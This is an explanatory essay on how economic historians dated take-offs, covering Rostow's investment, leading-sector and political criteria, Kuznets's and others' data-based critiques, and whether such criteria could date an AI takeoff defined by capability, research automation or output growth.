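# Historical criteria for dating economic take-offs, and whether they could date an AI take-off

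## What does it mean to date a take-off?

In economic history, a take-off is the short period in which growth in output per person becomes normal and lasting after centuries of being rare and temporary. The American economic historian W. W. Rostow gave the word this sense in 1956 and proposed ways to date a take-off. Other economists disputed both his method and his dates, and much of our knowledge of such criteria comes from that dispute. To date a take-off, economists look for a jump in the share of output invested, one very fast-growing industry, a change in institutions, or a break in the output figures themselves.

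Writers on artificial intelligence also use the word "takeoff", mostly without the hyphen, for a period in which AI goes from a small to a dominant influence on the world. To ask whether that period has begun is to ask for a date. Economic historians have been trying to date economic take-offs for seventy years, and much of their experience has been discouraging.

### Growth and doubling times

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. It is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a total that includes earlier growth. Output growing at *g*% a year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*/100) years, which is close to 70/*g* when *g* is small. Doubling takes 35 years at 2% a year and more than 450 years at 0.15%.

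Output per person in the United States has grown at close to 2 per cent a year for about a century and a half. It rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, nearly 17-fold, according to Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*. There was no comparable rise before then. The table below uses Jones's growth rates for Western Europe and the United States together, which are based on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

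| Period | Output per person, % a year | Population, % a year | Total output, % a year | Years for output per person to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.29 | about 580 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.43 | about 460 |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 2.25 | about 56 |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94 | 0.76 | 2.70 | about 36 |

Total output can grow simply because there are more people. Between 1500 and 1820, population growth accounted for about two thirds of the growth in total output, so a criterion based on total output may give a different date from one based on output per person.

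The table has no rows between 1500 and 1820, so 1820 is not necessarily the date of the change. Average growth of 0.15% a year over those 320 years could reflect slow, even growth throughout, or near-stagnation until 1780 followed by forty years at 1%. Figures this sparse show that growth changed, but not in which decade.

### Investment, capital and productivity

Investment here means spending on new buildings, machines and other equipment, and the investment rate is that spending as a share of output. The gross rate counts all of this spending, while the net rate excludes spending that only replaces worn-out capital. The gap between the two rates depends on the capital-output ratio, which is the value of capital divided by a year's output. Jones puts this ratio at about 3 for the United States counting all capital, 2 without housing, and just over 1 for private non-residential capital alone.

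Suppose an economy has capital worth three years' output, and 4% of that capital wears out each year. Replacing it takes 12% of output, so if gross investment is 16% of output, net investment is 4%. If the gross rate then rises by a quarter, to 20%, the net rate doubles to 8%. The claim that "the investment rate doubled" is therefore true only of net investment, but people often don't say whether they mean net or gross.

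A related quantity is the marginal capital-output ratio, the extra capital an economy needs to produce one more unit of yearly output. If the ratio is 3, a net investment rate of 6% gives growth of 2% a year. This calculation holds only if the ratio stays constant, which it may not.

The capital share is the part of income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. It averaged 34.2% in American private business between 1948 and 2000, according to the official figures that Jones uses. Economists need it to calculate growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output growth that increases in capital and labour do not explain. If an economy has a capital share of one third, and its capital grows by 3%, its labour by 1.5% and its output by 3%, then capital contributes one percentage point of the output growth (a third of 3) and labour contributes another (two thirds of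 1.5). The remaining point is TFP growth.

TFP is thus a residual that includes new technology, better organisation and measurement error. Its size also depends on the method used to calculate it. Jones finds that output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5% a year from 1948 to 2013, and he attributes 2.0 points of that to TFP. His figure includes growth from the capital that firms add because productivity has risen. The more common method attributes that growth to investment, and would put TFP's contribution at about 1.3 points on the same data. Both methods are valid, but anyone comparing TFP across two studies has to check which method each one uses.

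### The change, its cause and its recognition

Dating a take-off can mean identifying the year growth changed, identifying the year the cause of that change appeared, or recognising either event as it happens. Success at one of these tasks helps little with the others.

Economists usually date the American productivity slowdown to 1973, but they still disagree about its cause, which in Jones's judgment no one has convincingly identified. Output per hour grew by 3.3% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.6% a year from 1973 to 1995. The whole slowdown is in total factor productivity (TFP), the residual left after counting measured inputs, which is the part of growth that growth accounting explains least.

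Electricity in American factories is the reverse case, because the cause came long before the effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites historical research that dates productivity gains across manufacturing to two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND report, and its human authors checked it. Two historians who agreed on all the facts could still date the electrical transformation decades apart if one used the first installations and the other used the productivity figures.

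The economist Simon Kuznets, who did much to develop the measurement of national income, distinguished the characteristics of growth that one can observe and test from the basic factors behind them, which "can only be glimpsed and conjectured" (*Modern Economic Growth*, 1973). If he was right, a criterion that dates a cause of growth will usually rest on weaker evidence than one that dates a change in economic statistics.

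Real-time dating means identifying the start of a take-off from data available at the time, while retrospective dating uses everything learned since. The difference can be large even for recessions, which are much easier to see than a take-off. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organisation, keeps the standard chronology of US recessions, using monthly figures for employment, income, spending and production. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* shows that its committee has taken from 4 to 21 months to announce each turning point since 1980, because it waits "long enough to avoid any doubt". A take-off is an upturn, and the committee has taken about twice as long to confirm upturns as downturns, averaging about 15 months for troughs and about 7 for peaks.

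On 8 July 1981 the committee announced that a recovery had begun in July 1980. It later decided that economic activity had peaked again in July 1981, the same month as the announcement.

Changes in long-run growth are harder to date. If growth of output per person rises from 1% to 2% a year and stays there, after five years output per person is only about 5% higher than it would have been. A bad recession can offset that gain; in the Great Depression, American output per person fell by nearly 20% in four years. Economists therefore tend to date such changes long after they happen. Jones mentions a slowdown in American TFP growth that the economist John Fernald, writing in 2014, dated to 2003.

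### Four tests for a criterion

A good criterion should first of all be measurable. Kuznets (1963), an early critic of Rostow, regretted in *Notes on the Take-Off* that Rostow had not spelled out the characteristics that separate modern growth from older kinds. His own list includes a high and sustained rise in product per head, a rising share of capital formation in national product, and shifts of output and labour between industries. Historians can measure all of these where records exist. Kuznets thought they depended on a growing stock of useful knowledge and a society's capacity to develop suitable institutions, but it is much less clear how to measure those.

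The criterion should also separate take-offs from failed spurts. American output per hour grew by 1.6% a year in the early 1990s and by 3.0% a year from 1995 to 2000, as information technology spread. If a near-doubling of growth for five years were enough to count as a take-off, the United States would have qualified in 2000. Growth was still 2.7% a year up to 2007, but fell to 1.7% over the next six years, partly because of the Great Recession. Testing a criterion this way requires data on failed spurts as well as successes, because a study of only the countries that became rich cannot show whether its criterion would have produced false alarms elsewhere.

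Two careful people working separately from the same records should also arrive at the same date. They could differ over any choice left open, such as whether to use gross or net investment, which kinds of capital to count, whether to measure total output or output per person, and where one period ends and the next begins. The NBER weights its indicators by judgment, without a fixed rule. That works because everyone accepts the answer of a single committee, which historians of the Industrial Revolution don't have.

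The last test is delay, meaning how long after a take-off starts people must wait to apply the criterion. Better statistics shorten the wait for data, but not the wait for enough later years to show that the change lasted. Because a take-off is by definition lasting, no criterion can confirm one on the day it starts, and people can at best estimate its probability then.

There is a trade-off between identifying a take-off quickly and distinguishing it from a temporary spurt. A rule that requires ten years of faster growth will mistake fewer spurts for take-offs than a rule that requires three, but it will identify a take-off seven years later. Some criteria can be applied earlier because they date a possible cause of growth, such as investment or an invention. Using them requires evidence that growth usually follows.

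### Three meanings of "AI take-off"

Dating an AI take-off has an extra difficulty because people use the term for different events. It can mean a rapid rise in what the best systems can do, the automation of AI research, or faster growth in economic output.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies take-offs by capability, according to how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Applying this classification requires dates for both the beginning and the end. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) repeats the classification and notes that the criteria for a take-off having occurred are generally ambiguous. "Human level" is a particularly awkward starting point because a system may pass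 people at some tasks years before it passes them at others, in which case there is no single day on which it reached human level.

In the research sense, a take-off happens when AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that progress speeds up. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a feedback loop. AI systems add to the research workforce, which builds better systems, and these enlarge the workforce again, until years of progress fit into months or less. Diminishing returns to research and tasks that resist automation would work against the loop. GovAI thinks the loop could overcome them, but calls its evidence preliminary. This kind of take-off can at least be given a starting marker. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the take-off period starts with the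 first AI model that automates machine-learning engineering, and lasts 18 months if developers go at full speed. The marker looks precise, but it leaves open how much of an engineer's job a model must do to count as automating it.

Definitions based on output come closest to what economic historians mean by a take-off. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a slow take-off by the order in which world output completes doublings of different lengths. The blog post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which collects about a dozen usages, also describes Tobias Baumann's proposal to track how quickly the share of economic activity attributable to autonomous AI systems rises. Baumann's measure needs no human-level threshold, but it does require a way to decide which activity to attribute to AI, and national accounts do not record this.

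Some definitions contain more than one of these meanings. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define the speed of take-off as the time from near-human-level AI to AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas, but they also give an alternative end point, when AI does almost all economically productive work. The two end points could fall in different decades.

So far there are only opinions about how far apart they might be. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that gap probably reflects the wording of the questions, to which such surveys are very sensitive, and forecasts of capability have moved earlier since. Still, Sarma and colleagues sensibly point out that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an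 economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Capability could even rise steeply inside a few laboratories with no visible effect on output figures. But they also note that software spreads far faster than electric motors did and that capable systems might help with their own adoption, both of which could shorten the lag.

Output may also never grow fast enough to give a take-off date. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses "no takeoff" for the view that AI will never push world growth to a very high rate, perhaps 30% in a year, and points out that someone can hold this view and still expect superintelligent computers.

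## What were Rostow's criteria, and which dates did they give?

In *The Process of Economic Growth* (1952), Rostow defined "take-off" as an increase in the volume and productivity of investment that brings a sustained rise in real income per person, according to *Historical growth modelling*, a textbook chapter. The definition had no threshold or time limit, so a historian could hardly have used it to date a take-off. Rostow added both in *The Take-off into Self-sustained Growth*, an article in the *Economic Journal* of March 1956. He proposed that growth centres on "a relatively brief time interval of two or three decades" in which an economy and its society change so much that later growth is more or less automatic.

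The 1956 article had three stages: a long preparation, the take-off, and the regular growth that followed. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1959) expanded these to five. He began with traditional society, followed by a stage in which the preconditions for take-off develop. After the take-off itself come a drive to maturity and, last, an age of high mass consumption. His 1960 book of the same title, subtitled *A Non-Communist Manifesto*, brought the scheme to a wide public. The take-off remained central to the scheme, and Rostow called it "the great watershed in the life of modern societies".

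### The three conditions

Rostow required three things of a take-off, all within the same short period:

1. Productive investment rises from about 5% of national income or less to over 10%.
2. One or more substantial manufacturing industries grow at a high rate.
3. A political, social and institutional framework exists, or quickly emerges, that exploits the impulse from modern industry and keeps growth going.

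Rostow's investment condition concerns net investment, but not every test of it used net figures. Deaver's doctoral thesis, *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development* (1970), used United Nations figures for 1950 to 1966 to look for countries where gross investment was doubling as a share of output over twenty years. He chose gross figures because they were more reliable and available for more countries. But this is a much harder test than Rostow's. If replacing worn-out capital takes 12% of output, an increase in net investment from 5% to 10% of output raises gross investment only from 17% to 22%, which is less than a third.

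Rostow based his condition about manufacturing on the view that an industry normally grows fastest early in its life and then slows. While it is growing fast, it raises output per head, earns large profits that its owners put into new plant, draws workers into towns, and buys materials and machines from other industries. Such an industry is a leading sector. Because every leading sector eventually slows, the economy keeps growing only if new ones replace the old, and this succession was Rostow's reason for dividing economic history into stages. Cotton textiles led in Britain and New England, railways in the United States, France, Germany, Canada and Russia, and timber-cutting together with railways in Sweden. Railways are not manufacturing, but they bought large amounts of iron, coal and machinery from industries that are.

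The political condition is the hardest to define. Rostow wrote that a take-off usually brings a definitive victory for the people who want to modernise the economy, but he allowed that the victory could be a compromise, as in Germany, where the Junkers, the landed nobility of Prussia, kept much of their power. As a measurable substitute, Deaver used the growth of government consumption as a share of output, which is very different from what Rostow described. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk objected that one can recognise such a political framework only with hindsight.

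Rostow also used preconditions to separate a take-off from the many industrial booms that had come to nothing. Before modern industry could keep expanding, a country generally needed better transport, more productive farming, enough exports or foreign capital to pay for the equipment it could not yet make, and a national government able and willing to help. Most societies had to change their politics and social structure to meet these conditions. *The Take-Off*, the fourth chapter of the 1960 book, describes a different obstacle in the northern United States, Australia and perhaps Sweden, where people could live so well off land and natural resources that they had less reason to industrialise.

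Rostow explained that he allowed about two decades for a take-off because an economy had to show that it could suffer a shock, move its investment elsewhere and resume growing. A country that has had only five years of railway building may not have faced such a shock yet.

### Where the 5% and the 10% come from

The economist W. Arthur Lewis also gave investment this importance. In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954), he wrote that the central problem of development theory was to explain how a community that saved and invested 4 or 5% of its national income, or less, came to save 12 to 15% or more. He thought the central fact of economic development was rapid capital accumulation, in which he included knowledge and skills.

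Lewis also explained how the saving rate rises. In a poor country with more workers than its farms need, modern firms can hire more people without raising wages, so profits grow faster than national income. Capitalists save much of their profits, while landlords and workers save little, so the national saving rate rises without anybody becoming thriftier. Rostow similarly argued that the growth of modern industry moves income to people who save at high rates and lend or invest their savings within the modern sector. Unlike Rostow, Lewis did not tie the change to an interval of two or three decades.

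Rostow derived his percentages largely by arithmetic, using the Harrod–Domar model. In this model, the growth rate of total output equals the net investment rate divided by the marginal capital-output ratio. Subtracting population growth gives roughly the growth of output per person.

In the 1956 article Rostow assumed a capital-output ratio of 3.5. An economy that invests 5% of its income then grows by 5/3.5, or about 1.4% a year, and one that invests 10% grows by about 2.9%. If population grows by 1% a year, output per person rises by 0.4% a year at the lower investment rate, doubling in about 160 years, and by 1.9% a year at the higher rate, doubling in about 38 years.

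He also calculated how much investment a given rate of growth requires. With population growing by 1 to 1.5% a year, an economy has to invest between 3.5% and 5.25% of its income to stop output per person from falling. To raise output per person by 2% a year, it has to invest about 10.5 to 12.25%. An economy that passes from stagnation to steady growth must therefore raise its investment rate from around 5% to around 10% or more. This deduction is sound given the assumed ratio, but Rostow had not based his thresholds on observing the investment rate double in one country after another.

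The result changes a lot with the ratio. The table below gives annual growth in output per person, in %, when population grows by 1% a year.

| Marginal capital-output ratio | Net investment 5% | Net investment 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A country that invests 5% at a capital-output ratio of 2.5 grows as fast as one that invests 10% at a ratio of 5. So if investment becomes more productive, growth can speed up without a rise in the investment rate. Rostow's 1952 definition allowed for this by mentioning the productivity of investment, but his later threshold does not.

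Population growth matters just as much. Where population grows by 3% a year, as it did in some poor countries after the Second World War, investing 10% of national income at a capital-output ratio of 3.5 leaves output per person falling slightly. The 10% threshold is therefore significant only for countries with moderate population growth and a typical capital-output ratio.

### The dates

Rostow called the take-off dates in his 1956 article tentative and approximate. The table lists them alongside the dates when, according to his 1959 article, the same countries reached technological maturity, meaning they had applied the modern technology of the time to most of their resources. The last column is calculated from the others.

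| Country | Take-off | Maturity | Years from start of take-off to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1783–1802 | 1850 | 67 |
| France | 1830–60 | 1910 | 80 |
| Belgium | 1833–60 | – | – |
| United States | 1843–60 | 1900 | 57 |
| Germany | 1850–73 | 1910 | 60 |
| Sweden | 1868–90 | 1930 | 62 |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 1940 | 62 |
| Russia | 1890–1914 | 1950 | 60 |
| Canada | 1896–1914 | 1950 | 54 |
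| Argentina | from 1935 | – | – |
| Turkey | from 1937 | – | – |
| India | from 1952 | – | – |
| China | from 1952 | – | – |

Rostow dated most take-offs from what historians had written about industries, railways and politics. His definition suggests looking for the year in which a country's investment rate began to climb from 5% to 10%, but he had usable estimates of capital formation for only a few cases, such as Sweden. As Deaver points out, long series existed for only a few rich countries, seldom reached back to the supposed take-off, and were least reliable in their earliest years.

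Rostow usually dated the start of a take-off to what *The Take-Off* calls "a particular sharp stimulus". In Germany this was the revolution of 1848, and in Japan it was the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which replaced the shogun's government with one committed to modernisation. Sweden's stimulus was the opening of British and French markets to its timber in the 1860s. The United States in the late 1840s, and Canada and Russia in the mid-1890s, benefited from better export prices or large inflows of foreign capital. Britain's stimulus was mainly technological. Rostow dated its take-off "from, say, 1783", and the evidence could hardly support a more precise date.

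Identifying a stimulus still does not settle the year. Japan's came in 1868, but Rostow dated the start of its take-off to 1878. He leaned towards calling the period from 1878 to the mid-1890s take-off, but admitted that he lacked adequate data for Japan and that the period might instead be the end of the preconditions. Someone who chose that second reading would, from the same facts, have dated the start more than fifteen years later.

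Rostow's American take-off combines two booms, one in railways and manufacturing in the East during the 1840s and another in railway building in the Middle West during the 1850s. His dates describe the North and the West. In 1959 he said that the take-off of the American South "can only be dated from the 1930's", about ninety years after the national one. The table lists take-offs by country, so it leaves out the South's later date.

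Several of the closing years coincide with familiar breaks in political and business history: the eve of the American Civil War, the crash of 1873, and the outbreak of war in 1914. A historian could have picked these years without any figures on investment. Rostow gave even looser dates in the opening summary of his 1960 book, placing the French and American take-offs in "the several decades preceding 1860" and the German one in the third quarter of the nineteenth century.

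Seven of the eight gaps between Rostow's take-off and maturity dates are between 54 and 67 years, and the other, France's, is 80. Rostow called this pattern an oddity and said he had no argument or evidence to explain it, though he wondered whether sixty years of compound interest and three generations used to growth might have something to do with it. He insisted that he had arrived at the two sets of dates separately, but both came from his own reading of the same national histories, and he described the maturity dates as "rough symbolic dates". The similar gaps are therefore much weaker evidence for the dates than agreement between two measured series would be.

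### Exceptions and unfinished cases

Rostow acknowledged cases that did not fit his criteria, and some are hard to reconcile with the investment condition. France before 1914 grew while investing only about 5% of its income. At a capital-output ratio of 3.5, that investment would have raised output by 1.4% a year. Because the French population was almost stationary, nearly all of that growth would have gone to output per person, three times the gain in an economy with 1% population growth. Someone who waited for French investment to pass 10% would have missed the take-off that Rostow dated to 1830–60.

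The investment rate could also give false positives, since some economies that lacked the preconditions invested more than 5% and did not take off. Rostow gave Canada before the 1890s and Argentina before 1914 as examples of countries whose investment was already high in the preconditions stage. They were building the railways and other expensive works that modern industry would later need, and foreigners supplied much of the money. An observer of Canada in the 1880s who relied on the investment rate could have announced a take-off a decade or more before Rostow's date of 1896.

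For the countries at the bottom of the table, Rostow was trying to date take-offs as they happened. In 1956 he thought it too soon to judge whether the Indian and Chinese take-offs would succeed, and he was unsure about Turkey. Four years later he wrote that India and China had "launched their respective take-offs" during the 1950s. By then China was in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at forced industrialisation. Economists now usually date the lasting acceleration of both countries to around 1980. Rostow was more confident about Argentina, judging in 1956 that its take-off of the mid-1930s had by and large succeeded, but it became a standard example of growth that did not last.

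These are only a handful of cases, and Rostow hedged most of them. However, a take-off date is much less useful if the take-off may turn out not to be one, because it is then hard to distinguish from an ordinary boom. This weakens the possible defence that "launched" never meant "completed".

### "Essentially tautological"

In the 1959 article, Rostow wrote that one key manifestation of a take-off is that a society becomes able to sustain net investment of at least 10% a year. He then called this a "familiar (but essentially tautological) way of defining the take-off".

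He did not spell out the tautology, but it probably comes from how the marginal capital-output ratio is calculated. For any past period, the ratio is the investment rate divided by the growth rate. If it stays at 3.5, saying that the investment rate rose from 5% to 10% is the same as saying that growth rose from 1.4% to 2.9%, so the investment rate cannot give a date that the growth figures do not already give.

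The definition also makes it hard to refute the claim that take-offs require high investment. If investment above 10% is part of what "take-off" means, a list of successful countries that all invested more than 10% is no evidence for the claim. A defender could always say that a country which grew while investing only 5% had not taken off. Rostow kept France in his table instead of excluding it on these grounds, so he was not applying his own definition strictly.

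Evidence could refute Rostow's claim if historians dated the take-off from output per person alone, and then checked whether the investment rate doubled at about the same time. Kuznets made a comparison of this sort and found little support for Rostow in the available figures.

Even a positive answer would not show which came first, and an investment rate is useful as an early sign only if it rises before growth does. In a later memoir, *Development: The Political Economy of the Marshallian Long Period* (1984), Rostow wrote that if he could start again, he would say at the outset that the higher investment rate is "at least as much the result" of earlier growth in particular industries as a cause of growth. He recalled that the economist Albert Fishlow had found two theories of take-off in his work, one about particular industries and another about national totals. Rostow replied that he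 had always meant them as one theory, in which new industries expand and raise income and investment across the economy, which in turn increases demand for what those industries sell. He thought readers had misunderstood him partly because economists of the 1950s, accustomed to the Harrod–Domar model, naturally treated the investment rate as the driver of everything else.

On this later account, the cotton mills or the railways would give the earlier date, and the national investment rate would confirm it some years later. The requirement to "sustain" that rate delays confirmation further. If an economist in Berlin in 1855 had had perfect national accounts and seen net investment reach 10% of income, he would still not have known whether the German economy could keep it there through a crisis, and the next one came in 1857.

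## Did investment rates double when growth began?

Testing Rostow's investment condition requires figures from before, during and after each take-off, and very few countries have them. In 1960 the International Economic Association held a conference at Konstanz, in West Germany, to debate Rostow's theory. Kuznets examined the take-off as a general stage of growth, and the economic historians Phyllis Deane and H. J. Habakkuk examined Britain, which Rostow had treated as the prototype.

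### What Kuznets found

Kuznets wanted any stage of growth to have measurable features that, at least in combination, occurred in no other stage. He doubted that the take-off qualified, because he thought much of what Rostow attributed to it had already happened during the preconditions stage. A doubling of the investment rate was one of the few features that presumably had not happened earlier, so the case for a distinct take-off depended largely on whether investment had doubled in the periods Rostow named.

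In 1961 Kuznets published long national series that drew heavily on other economists' work and covered seven of Rostow's thirteen countries. Deaver compares these series with Rostow's dates. The table gives the four clearest comparisons, with investment net of depreciation as a share of national product.

| Country | Rostow's take-off | Net investment rate in or near it | When the rate reached 10% |
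|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | 6.5% in 1770–1800 | 1860s |
| Germany | 1850–73 | 8.4% in 1851–60 | by 1871–80 |
| Sweden | 1868–90 | 5.5% in the 1860s | 1930s |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 6.7% in 1887–96 | after the First World War |

Of the other three countries, only Canada had an investment rate that behaved much as Rostow's theory suggests. The American series begins in 1869, nine years after Rostow's take-off ended. Argentina invested well over 10% for most of the period from 1900 to 1930. Its rate fell below 10% in the 1930s, when Rostow thought it was taking off, and was back at 11.5% in 1945–54. Anyone relying on the 10% threshold would have dated Argentina's take-off at least a generation too early.

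Germany comes closer to Rostow's rule than it appears to in the table. Its investment rate rose from 8.4% in the 1850s to 11.6% in the 1870s, or about 0.16 percentage points a year. If it had risen at the same pace before 1850, it would have passed 5% in about 1834 and 10% in about 1866. It would then have doubled in roughly three decades, as Rostow required, but starting sixteen years before his date for Germany's take-off. Nobody can check the rate before 1850, because the German records start that year.

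Better early records would not make Sweden and Japan fit Rostow's rule, because both were still investing less than 10% when he thought their take-offs had finished. Sweden took another four decades to reach 10%, and Japan reached it only after the First World War.

Kuznets could not confirm "the doubling of capital investment proportions" or the sharp acceleration in growth that it implied, and he called his evidence inconclusive. That description is fair for the United States, where the figures start too late, but too cautious for Sweden and Japan.

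The dispute is about whether investment rates rose within two or three decades, not whether they rose at all. In *International Differences in Capital Formation and Financing*, Kuznets (1955) put net investment at 10 to 15% of national product in the leading industrial countries and at 5% or less in poor ones. If the rich countries were once poor, their rates must have risen at some point. But the series mostly show a slow climb, and a rise can look sudden simply because the records begin partway through it.

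### Britain's slow climb

Deane and Habakkuk (1963), in *The Take-off in Britain*, reported general agreement that Britain's crucial transformation was fairly rapid. They wrote that it certainly happened between 1750 and 1850 and probably took much less than the whole century, though some of the changes had begun centuries earlier and others were still going on.

Investment rose much more slowly than this. Deaver takes the figures below from Kuznets, who used work by Deane and others.

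| Period | Net investment, % of net national product |
|---|---|
| 1700–40 | 4 |
| 1740–70 | 5.5 |
| 1770–1800 | 6.5 |
| 1860–69 | 10 |

The investment rate took about 110 years to rise from 5.5% to 10%, measured from the midpoint of one period to the midpoint of the other. During Rostow's take-off of 1783–1802, it was probably near 6.5% or 7%. If Britain's transformation took much less than a century, as Deane and Habakkuk thought, it was over before the investment rate passed 10%.

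In this series, the figures before 1800 are for England and Wales, and the last one is for the whole United Kingdom. All of them measure national investment, which includes residents' investments abroad. Britain lent heavily abroad in the 1860s, so the share of its output invested in British railways, factories and houses was below 10%. Measured by domestic investment alone, Britain would have crossed Rostow's threshold even later.

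Historians have since revised the estimates of both investment and income. Charles Feinstein's estimates of the 1970s placed more of the rise before 1800, which fit Rostow's claim better. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts combined investment estimates with new figures for national income, which moved much of the rise into the early nineteenth century. Both measured gross investment, so their levels are not comparable with those in the table. Still, the estimated timing of the rise shifted by decades, first earlier and then later, as historians reworked the same records.

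### How a small error moves the date

A 10% error in estimated investment or income could move the date when Britain crossed the 10% threshold by about 20 to 25 years. In the table above, the British rate rises by 3.5 percentage points between about 1785 and about 1865, or 0.044 points a year if it rose in a straight line. If investment was 10% higher than estimated throughout, an estimated rate of 9.1% would be a true rate of 10%, and Britain would have crossed the threshold in about 1844 instead of 1865. If the investment estimate was correct but income was 10% lower than estimated, the date would be about 1842. If investment was 10% lower than estimated, and the rate kept rising at the same pace after 1865, the date would be about 1890.

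An error of 10% in either direction in the investment rate, which would be quite small for eighteenth-century statistics, leaves a range of more than forty years for the date. The date shifts by the error in the rate divided by the speed at which the rate is rising. If the rate had climbed from 5% to 10% in twenty years, as Rostow supposed, the same error would have moved the date by only about four years either way. The threshold therefore gives a reliable date only if investment rises quickly.

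Net investment figures have an additional source of error because they require an estimate of how much capital wore out. For Sweden, Kuznets had only gross figures, and the 5.5% in the table assumes that 60% of gross investment was net. If the true share was 70%, the Swedish rate was 6.4% in the 1860s and, assuming it rose in a straight line, reached 10% in about 1913 instead of the mid-1930s, but 1913 is still long after 1890.

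Some errors also have a predictable direction. Kuznets pointed out that the usual figures leave out most of the work that farmers did themselves to clear and improve land, which was a large part of investment in early periods. When a farmer stops draining his own fields and pays a contractor to do it, recorded investment rises even though no more land is being drained. This may account for part of any measured rise from 5% to 10%. Figures for later periods leave out research, among other things, so modern rates are too low as well.

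Kuznets thought the definition of capital was too narrow in any case. Economic growth also depends on education, health and other spending that national accounts count as consumption. He suggested that all spending that raises productivity might amount to half of national product in a rich country and only a few per cent in a poor one. Those were guesses, but if they were roughly right, comparing investment rates of 5% and 10% misses most of the difference in such spending.

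### Why a well-measured rate can mislead

Even with perfect figures, the investment rate would be a good way to date a take-off only if higher investment started growth. Critics call the belief that growth depends mainly on accumulating physical capital "capital fundamentalism". Boianovsky (2015), in *Beyond capital fundamentalism*, traces the phrase to the economists Pan Yotopoulos and Jeffrey Nugent, who in 1976 listed the belief among the dogmas of development economics. William Easterly later made it the main target of his criticism of foreign aid.

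The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey took the phrase "capital fundamentalism" from Easterly. In a chapter of *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) titled "Capital fundamentalism is wrong", she criticises passages by Lewis and Rostow. She thinks the modern rise in incomes came from innovation and a new respect for innovators, and that capital followed.

Rostow used an equation by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar for his percentages. Boianovsky argues that many writers unfairly blame the two men for capital fundamentalism. Both were studying why rich economies are unstable, and both worried that people might save too much. In the 1950s, development planners adapted the equation to calculate how much capital a country needed to reach a target growth rate.

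Harrod's own theory contradicts Rostow's use of the equation. Harrod distinguished the growth rate that would keep all of a country's savings in use from what he called the natural rate, a ceiling equal to population growth plus productivity growth from technical progress. Suppose that population and productivity each grow by 1% a year, so the natural rate is about 2%. If people save 10% of income and each extra unit of output needs 3.5 units of capital, output would have to grow by 2.9% a year to use all the savings. Rostow's arithmetic implies that it will, but under Harrod's theory growth cannot average more than 2%, so firms will often have idle capacity and the economy will tend towards depression.

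Diminishing returns are another reason to doubt that doubling investment doubles growth. Each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before. In Robert Solow's standard 1956 growth model, a lasting rise in the gross investment rate moves output per worker to a higher path, and growth then returns to the rate set by technical progress. With a capital share of one third, long-run output per worker is proportional to the square root of the investment rate, so doubling that rate raises output per worker by about 41%. If most of that gain takes fifty years, it adds less than 0.7 percentage points a year to growth on average over that period. For investment alone to produce the 17-fold increase in American output per person since 1870, the investment rate would have had to rise nearly 300-fold.

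Productivity can also rise without any increase in the investment rate. For this reason, Peter Bauer and Charles Wilson called Rostow's 10% figure arbitrary in a 1962 review, which Deaver summarises. They argued that income per head can keep rising with much lower net investment if technical progress is fast enough or the population is growing slowly. Replacing worn-out machines adds nothing to net investment, but it still raises productivity if the new machines are better. Kuznets noted that $100 spent on equipment in 1939 bought better equipment than $100 had in 1909, even after adjusting for prices.

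A given investment rate also means different things in different countries, as Rostow's own arithmetic on population growth showed. In the figures Kuznets collected in 1955, the low domestic rates came partly from Sweden before it industrialised and partly from England and France long after they had industrialised, when growth had slowed and people were sending their savings abroad. The level of the rate therefore does not show whether an economy has yet to take off or did so generations ago.

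Growth quite likely raises investment too. If the capital-output ratio stays at 3 and better technology lifts growth from 1% to 3% a year, net investment has to rise from 3% to 9% of output for capital to keep up. Economic historians would then see the investment rate triple around the time of the take-off, although technology had caused both the faster growth and the higher investment. Boianovsky reports that Domar similarly thought the marginal capital-output ratio was more likely a passive result of saving and technical progress than a cause of growth. Several development economists made the same objection in the 1960s, but most planners went on using the equation.

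### A test on 46 countries after 1950

Deaver used United Nations figures for 46 countries to look for take-offs in progress. He fitted a straight line to each country's gross fixed investment as a share of GDP, using up to seventeen years of data, and extended the line to twenty years to see whether the share doubled. He sorted the countries into five groups, using another economist's ranking by level of development. If Rostow was right, the doublings should have clustered near the bottom of that ranking.

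| Group | Countries | Countries where the rate doubled | Average change over 20 years | Average investment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed | 12 | 4 | +104% | 12.7% |
| Second | 7 | 1 | +14% | 14.9% |
| Third | 7 | 0 | +9% | 19.9% |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | +26% | 20.1% |
| Most developed | 17 | 3 | +51% | 22.2% |

The four doublings in the poorest group were in Malaysia, the Philippines, South Korea and Nigeria. Deaver left Pakistan out of the count because it had only seven years of figures. He thought the pattern gave some support to Rostow, but admitted he could not establish which countries were in the take-off stage.

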